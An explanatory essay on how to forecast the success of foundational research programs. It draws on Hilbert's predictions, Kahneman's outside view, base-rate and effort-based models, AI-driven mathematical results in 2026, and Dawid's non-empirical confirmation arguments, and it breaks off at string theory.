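# Forecasting whether a foundational research program will succeed

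## What it means to forecast a research program

A foundational research program is a linked set of aims and methods with which researchers try to give a whole subject its basic concepts, laws or proofs. In the 1920s, the German mathematician David Hilbert led an effort to prove, by elementary reasoning, that the axioms of mathematics can never yield a contradiction. In another program, starting in the 1950s, artificial intelligence researchers tried to build machine reasoning out of formal logic. People who join or fund such a program commit years of work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, so they need to estimate its chances. Scholars disagree about how good such an estimate can be.

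Hilbert himself made a famous forecast of this kind, though about single problems. In a lecture on number theory at Göttingen in 1919 or 1920, he named three problems that look simple and are extremely hard. One was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points govern how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Hilbert said that there had been much recent progress on the problem and that he was very hopeful of living to see a proof. Another was Fermat's last theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. He said that it apparently demanded entirely new methods and that perhaps the youngest people in the room would see it solved. The other problem was to prove that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any polynomial with whole-number coefficients. He said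 that nobody present would live to see that proof.

Carl Ludwig Siegel attended the lecture as a student, and Constance Reid reported his recollection in her biography of Hilbert. Cosgrave quotes the passage at length in *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider*. The words are therefore Reid's paraphrase of a memory, and the date is approximate, since Siegel arrived in Göttingen in 1919 and Reid later calls it the 1920 lecture. But Siegel also reminded Hilbert of the remark in a letter about ten years after the lecture, so the story is unlikely to have arisen later.

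The three problems were solved in the opposite order. Aleksandr Gelfond proved the transcendence of a related family of numbers in 1929, and Rodion Kuzmin proved that of 2^√2 itself in 1930. Siegel had found his own proof for 2^√2 but declined to publish it because he was sure Gelfond would find one. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, Kuzmin's result prompted Gelfond to tackle the general case. Gelfond and Siegel's doctoral student Theodor Schneider independently settled it in 1934. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, repaired an error in it in September 1994 and published it in 1995. The Riemann hypothesis came last, long after Hilbert's death in 1943. Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a proof on 20 November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it by computer the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*,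 2026).

This story is weak evidence, because a random ranking of three problems would be exactly backwards one time in six, and people retell the story because the order came out backwards. Hilbert's reasons are more instructive than his accuracy. The progress he spoke of was real. *Prime Obsession* (Derbyshire, 2003) describes how the proof of the prime number theorem in 1896 turned attention to the Riemann hypothesis, and how J. E. Littlewood made one of the earliest major advances on it in 1914. Hilbert took progress around the problem as a sign that a solution was near. An early signal is a feature of this sort, visible before the outcome and offered as evidence about it. His overall judgement was a tractability intuition, an expert's sense of what work can achieve that does not come from an explicit model or from data.

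### Programs, conjectures and kinds of outcome

A conjecture has a fixed statement, so a proof or counterexample leaves little to argue about. A program is less well defined, because its members revise their aims as they go and their methods may outlive those aims. Even the 23 problems that Hilbert set out in Paris in 1900 are not all conjectures in the strict sense. MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, classes the fourth, sixteenth and twenty-third as too vague ever to count as solved (though it also lists the sixteenth as unresolved) and treats the sixth as a matter for physics. The eighth problem includes the Riemann hypothesis, but Hilbert also asked for a closer test of Riemann's formula for the number of primes. Forecasting that mathematicians will solve the eighth problem is therefore different from forecasting that they will prove the Riemann hypothesis.

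A program also needs several things to go right. If its aim depends on four results, each with an independent 80 percent chance of success, the probability of getting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The chances are seldom independent, though. The four results may rest on one underlying idea and succeed or fail together, in which case the probability is closer to 80 percent. A forecaster therefore has to judge how much the results depend on one another as well as how hard each one is to achieve.

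A research program can end in at least four ways. Researchers may reach the aim as they announced it. They may reach a weaker form of it, as Hilbert allowed in his seventh problem, which asked for a proof that numbers like 2^√2 are transcendental "or at least" irrational. Someone may refute the aim while the by-products keep their value. Hilbert's program is the usual example, and the historian Jeremy Gray suggests that the 23 problems have perhaps been the more enduring part of Hilbert's legacy. Or the program may stall, with the aim neither reached nor refuted, as people move to other work. It can be judged stalled only as of a particular date, because work can resume. Alpöge's proof, for example, came 112 years after Littlewood's advance.

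A "chance of success" is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies which of these endings count as success. Two researchers who fully agree about a program's prospects could give it 60 percent and 10 percent, if the first counts any useful weakened result and the second counts only the original aim.

### True, tractable, worth pursuing

People arguing about research tend to confuse three further questions: whether a claim is true, whether a given amount of work is likely to settle it, and whether anyone should be doing that work now. Tractability here means the likelihood that a given amount of work will reach the program's aim. A program is pursuit-worthy if it deserves work now, and a person can think so without believing that the program is right.

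Hilbert's lecture shows that the answers can differ widely. He treated all three claims as true and forecast only when they would be proved. He thought the problem of 2^√2 was out of reach for everyone in the hall, yet he had put it on his list in 1900 because he thought a solution "must lead us to entirely new methods". He rated the problem low on tractability and high on pursuit-worthiness, which is consistent.

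He also made his forecast in lifetimes, but a problem's tractability depends on how much effort it takes to solve. A problem may stay open for a century because it resists every attempt or because few people work on it, and the time elapsed doesn't show which. A forecast in lifetimes also doesn't account for changes in tools. Alpöge's proof fills 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and no one in 1920 could have had that kind of work in mind.

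A rough calculation shows how tractability bears on whether a program is worth pursuing. Let p be the chance of reaching the aim, V the value of reaching it, B the expected value of by-products, and C the value of the money spent plus whatever the same people would have achieved elsewhere. The program is worth pursuing when pV + B is greater than C. With p = 0.05, V = 100, B = 3 and C = 6, the left side is 8, so the work is worth doing even though it will probably fail. Without the by-products, the left side is 5 and the work is not worth doing. Two people who agree on p may therefore still disagree about whether to join, because they estimate V, B or C differently.

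### Putting a number on it

Hilbert made clear what would count as success and by when, which most long-range forecasters don't do. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes the grantmaker's largely unsuccessful attempt to learn from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Others were precise but hard to check. Hilbert's remark about Fermat has the same problem, because a listener aged 18 in 1920 would have been about 93 when Wiles's proof appeared, and nobody can tell whether he was right without a list of the audience.

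The forecasters also rarely attached probabilities. "Very hopeful" and "perhaps" might mean 60 percent or 90, and the difference matters because a forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if he claimed 50 percent confidence but overconfident if he claimed 90. The standard measure for numerical forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose, for illustration, that Hilbert had given 70 percent to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in his lifetime and 5 percent to a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental in the lifetime of anyone present. The Riemann hypothesis was not proved in his lifetime, so he scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The proof for 2^√2 did come in time, so he scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025. His average is about 0.70, whereas anyone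 who had answered 50 percent to both questions would have scored 0.25.

If an event's real chance is q and a forecaster states p, the expected squared gap between forecast and outcome is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by stating an honest probability. The second term does not depend on the forecast. It is largest, at 0.25, for an even chance, and falls to 0.09 for a 10 percent chance. This is one reason scores from different fields are not directly comparable. Open Philanthropy points out that forecasters of weather and sport may score better than forecasters of new social movements only because their questions are easier. A fair test compares the expert with a simple rival method on the same questions.

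Almost no such tests span the length of a research program. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known scored study of expert forecasts, on politics and economics, and the "long-term" results he published in 2005 mostly covered three to five years.

### Inside view and outside view

Hilbert argued from the details of each problem, looking at what mathematicians had recently proved about it and what methods it seemed to need. Forecasting researchers call this the inside view. A forecaster who takes the outside view sets most of the details aside and asks how similar cases turned out. These cases form the reference class, and the share that succeeded is the base rate.

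In 1920, a forecaster could have taken a crude outside view and guessed that the longer a problem has been open, the longer it is likely to stay open. Fermat's claim was then about 280 years old and Riemann's 61, while Hilbert had posed the question of 2^√2 only 20 years before. By this rule, 2^√2 would be settled first, which is correct, and Riemann's hypothesis before Fermat's claim, which is wrong. That ordering is still more accurate than Hilbert's. But Leonhard Euler had made a conjecture closely related to the 2^√2 question in the eighteenth century. If the 2^√2 problem is dated from Euler, Riemann's hypothesis becomes the youngest of the three and the rule puts it first, as Hilbert did. The outside view therefore still requires judgement in choosing the reference class and deciding when a case starts.

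The inside view can also fail, because the details that matter may lie where no expert is looking. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger Zvi (2026) reports that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

### Hindsight and the cases that survive

As a source of better signals, history misleads in two ways. The first is hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. Hilbert's seventh problem shows how this happens. To prove in 1929 that e^π is transcendental, Gelfond supposed that it was algebraic. The function e^(πz) would then take algebraic values at every point a + bi with a and b whole numbers. He expanded the function in a series built on those points and estimated the size of the coefficients. The growth of the function keeps the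 nth coefficient below roughly e^(−n log n), while the arithmetic of algebraic numbers keeps any nonzero coefficient above roughly e^(−½ n log n). For large n, no nonzero coefficient can satisfy both bounds, so all the later coefficients must be zero. That would make e^(πz) a polynomial, which it is not.

Cosgrave's exposition shows that George Pólya had used the same kind of argument in 1916, on functions that take whole-number values at 0, 1, 2 and so on. So part of the method was in print when Hilbert spoke. But nothing marked Pólya's theorem out from a great many others as the one that mattered, even if a historian who knows the outcome can easily connect it to Gelfond's work and wonder how Hilbert missed it. Another part of the method did not yet exist. *Auxiliary functions in transcendence proofs* (2009) explains that both of the 1934 proofs rest on a specially built function of a type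 that Siegel introduced in 1932. Siegel used a counting argument to show that such a function must exist, since there is always a nonzero solution when there are more unknown coefficients than equations. The only safeguard against hindsight is to work from what people wrote at the time, including what they wrote about problems that looked just as promising and went nowhere.

The second difficulty is that those other problems are hard to find. In his 1900 lecture, Hilbert remarked that each age either solves the problems it inherits or casts them aside as profitless. He also cited Karl Weierstrass, who considered himself lucky to have found an important problem at the start of his career. Mathematicians who spent their early years on a problem that led nowhere had less reason to talk about it. The resulting survivorship bias can be large. Suppose 10 of 100 programs succeed, and historians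 remember 9 of the successes but only 9 of the 90 failures. Half of the remembered programs succeeded, although the true base rate is one in ten. Failures can also be over-remembered if they are spectacular enough. Open Philanthropy found that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of selected examples, with people who think it feasible citing successful forecasts and skeptics citing failed ones.

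### Four views

Researchers who accept these difficulties draw different conclusions from them. On the base-rate view, a forecaster should start from how often comparable efforts have succeeded and adjust that figure for the details of the case only as far as the evidence warrants. Defenders of the structural view hold that early signs, such as a precisely stated aim or partial results that build on one another, already help predict how a program will end. On the track-record view, a forecaster should look mainly at how the program develops over time, especially whether its researchers predict new facts when they meet new problems or only patch the program after each failure. The most sceptical view is that nobody can identify successful programs in advance reliably enough to justify concentrating on them, so funders and researchers should spread their effort over many programs.

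## The base-rate view: start from how often such efforts succeed

The best-known case for starting from the base rate is a story the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told about his own mistake. In the 1970s he persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course on judgement and decision making. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the team he assembled to write it included experienced teachers, some of his students and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development who was dean of education at the Hebrew University. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, had tried out a few lessons, and felt the work was going well. Kahneman then asked each person to estimate how long a complete draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years, according to the study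 guide LitCharts.

Kahneman next asked Fox how similar teams had fared, in an exchange Collins quotes in *The outside view*. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team below average, "but not by much". The team delivered its textbook after eight years, and nobody ever used it.

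Fox's estimate, a few moments earlier, had been much like everyone else's. He already knew the record of similar teams but did not think to consult it until Kahneman asked. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993) draw on psychological research to argue that this mistake is general. People tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics, and their forecasts are too optimistic because they anchor them on plans and scenarios. The founders of a research program are especially prone to this mistake, since they usually recruit people by explaining how their program differs from earlier ones.

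In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster takes the base rate as a first estimate and only then adjusts for what is special about the new case. Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. Suppose one in ten comparable programs succeeded, which puts the odds of success at 1 to 9. If some early signal was three times as common among the successes as among the failures, seeing it raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25 percent chance. An enthusiast who looks only at the signal might say 70 percent. If 25 percent is right, the enthusiast's expected Brier score is 0.39, worse than the 0.19 expected for the forecaster who started from the base rate.

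### How long conjectures stay open

The procedure needs a class of cases with recorded outcomes, and mathematics has the nearest thing to one. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a study by AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence for forecasts about AI. In 2014 the group listed conjectures it found on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved. The group updated the list in 2020.

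Averaging only the resolved conjectures would underestimate how long conjectures last, but nobody knows how long the open ones will last. The group therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical statistics. If 20 conjectures were still open at a given age and one was resolved at that age, the estimated share still open drops by a twentieth. A conjecture posed 30 years ago and still unresolved counts as open at every age up to 30 and then drops out of the calculation.

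An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely. On such a curve, the chance that someone solves an open problem in a given year (the hazard rate) is the same however long the problem has been open. The rate here is about 0.6 percent a year, or 6 percent over ten years.

Bergal lists several biases. People may forget old conjectures that nobody ever solved, which would make the estimated half-life too short, or remember a conjecture because it was hard, which would make it too long. The latter part of the curve rests on few data points, and Bergal does not state how many conjectures the list contains. The close fit is also a little suspicious, because if conjectures differ in difficulty, mathematicians should resolve the easy ones first, and the hazard rate should fall with age. A list of notable conjectures could hide this decline, because a conjecture that someone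 proves within a year or two seldom has time to become notable.

### Forecasting from the length of the wait

An old rule of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace does make the forecast depend on age. Assume that a problem has the same chance θ of being solved in every year, that nobody knows θ, and that at the start every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n failed years in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ. After n failures, therefore, the probability density of θ is (n + 1)(1 − θ)ⁿ, which favours small values more and more as n grows. The chance that the next m years fail as well is the average of (1 − θ)ᵐ over that density:

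∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − θ)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dθ = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

The chance of success within m years is 1 minus this, or m/(n + m + 1). A problem that has been open for 40 years has a 10/51, or about 20 percent, chance of being solved in the next 10 years, and an even chance of being solved in the next 41.

The rule is useless for young problems. It gives a brand-new problem a 50 percent chance of success in its first year, or 92 percent (12/13) if the forecaster counts in months. This happens because the rule starts by assuming that a 90 percent chance of success each year is as plausible as a 1 percent chance, which nobody believes of a hard problem. The assumption matters less as failures accumulate. For the problem that has been open for 40 years, counting in months still gives 20 percent.

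Laplace's figure for that problem is more than three times the 6 percent that the exponential curve gives. The two methods agree for problems about 160 years old. The Riemann hypothesis was 166 years old at the end of 2025, and both methods give a 0.6 percent chance of a proof in 2026.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Both methods count years rather than the work that solves problems. Owen Cotton-Barratt counts effort instead in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He considers problems that people need to solve only once and whose difficulty is so uncertain that, for any X, they would put at most a 30 percent chance on it lying between X and 10X. He assumes that researchers solve a problem completely once they have spent D units of effort on it, and not at all before then. Because D is so uncertain, he proposes a log-uniform prior,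 which makes D as likely to lie between 10 and 20 as between 1,000 and 2,000.

The forecast follows in a few steps. Let x be the effort so far, without success, and b the greatest effort that the problem could need. D must then lie between x and b, and its logarithm is equally likely to be anywhere between ln x and ln b, a stretch of length ln(b/x). Raising the total effort from x to kx covers a part of that stretch with length ln k. The chance of success is therefore

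ln k / ln(b/x)

If researchers have spent 10 person-years on a problem that could need up to 10,000, doubling the effort has a 10 percent chance of success (ln 2/ln 1,000). This estimate is not very sensitive to the guessed upper limit. Raising the limit a hundredfold, to a million person-years, lowers the chance only to 6 percent.

If the first doubling fails, the next has a slightly better chance of success, 11 percent, because less of the range is left. But it takes 20 person-years instead of 10, so the chance per person-year falls from 1 percent to about 0.6 percent. Cotton-Barratt compares this log-uniform model with the Pareto distribution, in which one more unit of effort after z failed units succeeds with chance α/z, where α is a constant that reflects how hard such problems tend to be. Laplace's rule is very nearly the case α = 1. In the log-uniform model, 1/ln(b/z) replaces α and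 starts at 0.14 in the example, so a doubling of effort has a 10 percent chance of success, compared with about an even chance under Laplace's rule.

If work on the 40-year-old problem continues at a steady pace, and solving it could take up to a thousand times the effort already spent, the chance of success in the next ten years is 3 percent. The three methods therefore give 3, 6 and 20 percent for the same case. These estimates vary widely, but even someone who starts from the highest needs strong evidence to conclude that a solution within the decade is more likely than not.

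All these formulas assume that a solution exists. Suppose a program's aim has a 50 percent chance of being achievable and, if achievable, would take between 1 and 10,000 person-years, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Ten person-years without success rule out a quarter of that range. The chance that the aim is achievable then falls to 43 percent, and the chance that doubling the effort will succeed is 4 percent, rather than the 10 percent it would be if a solution were certain to exist. This correction is often small for a conjecture, because a counterexample also settles the question. It can be large for a program such as Hilbert's, whose aim may be proved unachievable.

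### What counts as a similar case

Fox could recall a number of curriculum teams. Nobody has a comparable list of foundational research programs that gives each program's aim, as its founders announced it, and how it ended. Cotton-Barratt's model can't replace such a list, because it represents ignorance about difficulty and contains no record of past cases. The conjecture data do record past cases, but the cases are mathematical conjectures. Bergal suggests using the data for open theoretical problems in AI only to the extent that those problems resemble mathematical ones.

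Estimating a program's chances from data on conjectures also requires an assumption about how much the program's results depend on one another, because the data cannot show this. On the exponential curve, a conjecture has a 26 percent chance of being resolved within 50 years. A program that needs four such results then has less than a half percent chance if they are independent, and about a 26 percent chance if either all four are resolved or none are. Only someone who knows the mathematics can choose between the two figures.

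A forecaster with a complete list of past programs would still have to decide which ones are similar to the program in question. In the 1920s, Hilbert's program belonged with attempts to put a branch of mathematics on a sound axiomatic footing, as Hilbert had done for geometry in 1899. It also belonged with attempts to place human knowledge beyond doubt, which philosophers had made for centuries without agreeing that any had succeeded. The first class suggests a high chance of success and the second a low one.

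Statisticians usually combine a narrow class with a broad one. Suppose 2 of 5 closely similar programs succeeded, and 10 of 100 loosely similar ones. The forecaster might count the broad class as ten extra cases with one success among them, which makes 3 successes in 15, or 20 percent. But the choice of ten is a judgement about how alike the programs are, and someone who chose 50 would get 13 percent. Defenders of the base-rate view can accept this. They claim that the judgement is now explicit, so critics can dispute it, whereas Fox's colleagues had nothing to dispute in his first estimate.

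### The hazard rate in 2026

A more serious difficulty is that hazard rates change. All three methods assume that the yearly chance of a solution stays level or drifts slowly if work continues at a steady pace, but in 2026 it rose sharply. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 problems had been resolved by mathematicians and AI systems. They resolved 32 in the six months to early December, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

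The exponential curve would have worked well for the earlier period. With 100 open problems, it predicts about 18 solutions over those 34 years. For six months of 2026, it predicts 0.3, which is too low by a factor of about a hundred, and chance cannot explain an error that large. The AI results also weren't limited to one convenient kind of problem. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results from the previous decade.

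The count does not show how often AI failed. The best evidence for that is OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which gave results on 372 problems. OpenAI said it had given its model about 4,000, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the success rate was about 9 percent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives OpenAI's own breakdown, in which 63 percent of the 372 are full solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases. If only full solutions count as successes, the rate falls to about 6 percent.

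Such a figure is rare in the history of research because people usually record their successes and forget how many attempts they made. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a fixed set of open problems for testing AI, gives this as one reason for having a set that supplies a "denominator". The denominator still depends on who picks the problems. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made progress with the main result for at least a decade. theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them, which would be a success rate of 2 percent. A commenter at the newsletter Understanding AI guessed between 1 and 5 percent, and noted that AI had by then solved 3 of the 50 problems in Epoch's set. Leech and colleagues point out that another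 OpenAI announcement before October had a success rate of 45 percent. The rates of 2, 45 and 9 percent within a few months mostly reflect different selections of problems, not how fast the models were improving, which is the reference-class difficulty again.

### Counting effort instead of years

Defenders of the base-rate view can reasonably reply to the events of 2026 that the hazard should be counted per unit of effort, and that AI did many years' worth of work in months. If the hazard per unit of effort is constant, solving 32 percent of a set of problems takes as much work as mathematicians used to do in 65 years. On the log-uniform model, with a ceiling of a thousand times the earlier effort, it takes about eight times all the previous work. Neither amount is absurd for machines that run in thousands of copies. Counting effort also corrects a flaw in Laplace's rule, which treats 40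 years of neglect the same as 40 years of hard work.

The base-rate view needs a unit to count, and choosing one is difficult. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The August results were also cheap. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's figure of about $2,000 for the tokens behind all ten solutions.

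Suppose that mathematicians had already put only one person-year, costing $100,000, into a typical problem on OpenAI's list. Another $1,000 raises the total by 1 percent. With the same ceiling, the log-uniform formula gives a chance of success of ln 1.01/ln 1,000, or 0.14 percent. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9 percent of the problems, more than sixty times that rate. Including a share of the model's training cost for each problem would narrow the gap, but OpenAI trained the model for many purposes, and there is no obvious rule for dividing the cost. One could instead measure the model's effort by what it achieves, and count three hours of computing as several years of a mathematician's time. But the formula would then fit any success rate, so it could not have predicted this one.

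Part of the explanation may be that efforts differ in kind. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* analyses a solver who must divide a budget among approaches of unknown quality. A failure may mean either that the problem is hard or that the approach was bad, but Cotton-Barratt's formula attributes every failure to difficulty. If many of the earlier failures came from bad approaches, they show little about the prospects of a solver that tries different ones. This suggests that effort is a good unit only while the methods stay roughly the same.

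If methods stay the same, base-rate reasoning still applies to AI. The roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model made no progress are on average harder for that model than the full list was, so a second run of the same length would probably succeed less often. However, the effort varied across problems. Leech and colleagues report that the release's main result on the Riemann zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, and TechSpot notes that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on computing for a single earlier problem, Navier–Stokes. Some problems seem to be far beyond these methods. In *Open No More*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) judged that none of the October results brought anyone closer to settling P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

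A researcher deciding whether to join a program needs to know what some extra work would achieve, so the hazard per unit of effort is the useful quantity. A funder who needs a date must also forecast how much work other people and machines will do, and by what methods, which nobody could have learned from a record that ended in 2025. It is also unclear how far the new success rates apply to foundational programs, because researchers in a young program may still be looking for the concepts they need to state their problems, whereas someone could write down each of OpenAI's 4,000 problems and give it to a model.

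## The structural view: read the signs in a program's early results

To adjust a base rate for an early signal, a forecaster needs to know how much more common the signal is among successful research programs than among failed ones. Nobody has counted this, so defenders of the structural view try to estimate it by reasoning about how likely a program's early results would be if its central idea were wrong.

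George Pólya, who had used part of Gelfond's method in 1916, later described this kind of mathematical reasoning in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). The book gives what he called the fundamental inductive pattern: if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, then A becomes more credible. The blog post *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* quotes his remark that no reasonable person seems to doubt this. But he distinguished it from proof, calling plausible reasoning "hazardous, controversial, and provisional" in a preface reproduced in Cut the Knot's *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*.

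How much more credible A becomes depends on how surprising B is. The mathematician Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, explains this with Bayes' rule. Because A implies B, the chance of B given A is 1, and the rule becomes

P(A | B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)]

Suppose a mathematician gives A a 30 percent chance of being true. If B has only a 5 percent chance of being true when A is false, confirming B raises the probability of A to 90 percent. If B has a 90 percent chance of being true even when A is false, confirming B raises the probability of A to only 32 percent.

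Gowers's main example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. Checking that 10,000,000 is such a sum adds almost no evidence, because primes of that size are so plentiful that some pair would very probably add up to it by chance. Counting the ways to write each even number as a sum of two primes is far more informative. Number theorists have a model in which the primes are scattered at random, apart from the constraints that small divisors impose. In this model, even multiples of 3 have on average about twice as many such sums as other even numbers. The actual counts agree closely with the model's formula, which would be a strange coincidence if the model were wrong. Under the model, a counterexample is extremely unlikely.

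Gowers was therefore almost certain in 2023 that the conjecture was true, although it had been open since 1742. Pólya's patterns apply mainly to whether a statement is true, so a forecaster who wants to know about tractability needs a different A, such as "this approach can reach the program's aim". A sound approach makes early successes likely but does not guarantee them, so P(B | A) is less than 1 and observing B raises the probability of A by less.

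The hardest number to estimate is P(B | not A). Gowers illustrates the danger with e^(π√163), which is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…. Anyone who calculated it to twelve decimal places would conclude that it was a whole number, since it is hard to imagine why a run of nines that long would stop. It comes so close to a whole number because it is the sum of a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640320³ and 744, and whose other terms are tiny. When people judge that a result would be unlikely if an idea were wrong, they consider only the explanations they have thought of.

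### Dawid's three arguments

Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, has tried to show that scientists can learn something about the explanations nobody has thought of. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid 2017) sets out three observations that can raise the probability that a theory is viable, even when nobody has been able to test it. A theory is viable if its predictions agree with all the data that anyone could collect within a given range, for example in collisions up to a certain energy.

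One observation is that scientists have looked hard for an alternative to the theory and found none. Another is that similar theories in the same field usually proved viable once someone tested them, a version of what Pólya called reasoning from analogy. A third is that the theory was designed to solve one problem but unexpectedly explains others.

Dawid traces all three to a single hypothesis, that very few theories could account for the existing data. If so, a search for alternatives will tend to fail, and the theories scientists do find will tend to be right. Less obviously, the hypothesis would also explain why a theory built for one problem can unexpectedly solve others. If only one theory is possible, it must solve every problem, but if there are many more possible theories than problems, there is no particular reason to expect a theory built for one problem to solve another.

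He accepts that each argument is weak alone. Scientists may have found no alternatives because they were not clever enough. Past successes are irrelevant if the new theory is of a different kind. A theory may explain more than expected because the problems themselves are connected, and a rival theory could use that connection too. He therefore claims substantial support only when two or three of the arguments apply together, and he says this kind of evidence has never been conclusive in any field.

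Dawid does not extend this defence to beauty or gut feeling, because nobody can measure them and no observation connects them with success. The same criticism applies to intuitions about tractability unless someone has checked them against outcomes. Dawid also doubts that a theory gains support by inspiring new mathematics, since a theory of a world more complicated than ours might inspire even more.

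Dawid's strongest example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their masses. Physicists trusted it for decades before experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012. According to Stockholm University's *To trust or not to trust theories in contemporary cosmology*, Dawid attributes their confidence to the lack of any other satisfactory explanation and to the standard model's earlier successes. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit disagrees in *String Theory and Post-Empiricism* (2014). He points out that physicists did have alternatives, though these were more complicated and had no evidence behind them, and that the standard model had passed a huge number of precise tests. The Higgs case therefore shows little about a theory that hasn't been tested.

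### The no-alternatives theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search can count as evidence. Let T be the claim that a theory agrees with all past and future observations, and F the fact that scientists have found no alternative to it. They make five assumptions:

- Once the number of alternatives is known, F gives no further information about T.
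- The difficulty of finding alternatives is independent of how many exist.
- F never becomes more likely as the number of alternatives grows, and never less likely as the difficulty grows.
- T never becomes more likely as the number of alternatives grows.
- For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the smaller number makes both T and F strictly more likely.

It follows that P(T | F) is greater than P(T). To see why, let yᵢ be the probability that exactly i alternatives exist, tᵢ the chance of T in that case, and fᵢ the chance of F in that case, averaged over levels of difficulty. Then

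P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ)

If i is smaller than k, neither bracket can be negative, and if i is larger, neither can be positive. So no product in the sum is negative, and the last assumption makes at least one of them positive. A second theorem extends the result to people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain of it.

The theorem does not show that the increase is large, and a simple example suggests that it may not be. Suppose a theory has a 20 percent chance of having no alternatives, in which case it is certainly right, and an 80 percent chance of having nine, in which case it has a one in ten chance of being right. Its overall chance of being right is then 28 percent. Suppose also that the search for alternatives is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that scientists would miss all nine 90 percent of the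 time if it is hard and 10 percent of the time if it is easy. If they find none, the theory's chance of being right rises to 40 percent, but the chance that the search is hard rises more, from 50 to 77 percent.

Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that this second effect limits their argument, since a failed search may do more to show that a problem is too complicated for current science than to support the theory. The effect matters even more to someone forecasting a research program, because the same evidence can make the program's central idea more likely to be true and the program less likely to finish soon.

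To get a larger increase, Dawid and colleagues suggest using the field's past successes to estimate how many alternatives there are. If those successes raise the chance of no alternatives from 20 to 50 percent, the theory starts at 55 percent, and the failed search for alternatives raises it to 70. Most of the gain then comes from the field's record, which is a base rate, so the forecaster again has to decide which past theories are similar enough to count.

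The philosopher Tushar Menon objects that the confirmation may be negligible. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that a successful field can plausibly supply the starting probabilities the argument needs. *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, a note on the theorem, objects more fundamentally that the proof cannot convince an empiricist who did not already accept non-empirical confirmation. The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a historical reason to distrust failed searches, arguing that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of serious alternatives to their theories. Magnus (2009) discusses his case in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*. Dellsén replies to Stanford in *Realism and the absence of rivals* that the likelihood of undiscovered rivals depends on social and historical conditions, including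 how a scientific community is organised. This suggests looking at who searched for alternatives and how hard they searched.

### String theory as a test

String theory is the program for which Dawid developed his arguments. It aims to be a single theory of all matter and forces, in which the basic objects are tiny vibrating strings and loops instead of points. Wolchover (2026), in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, traces it to a formula that Gabriele Veneziano wrote down in 1968 to describe particles called hadrons. Hadrons turned out not to be strings, but physicists noticed that a closed loop of string would behave like a graviton, the hypothetical quantum unit of gravity. The mathematics required ten dimensions, six of which would have to be curled up too small to see.

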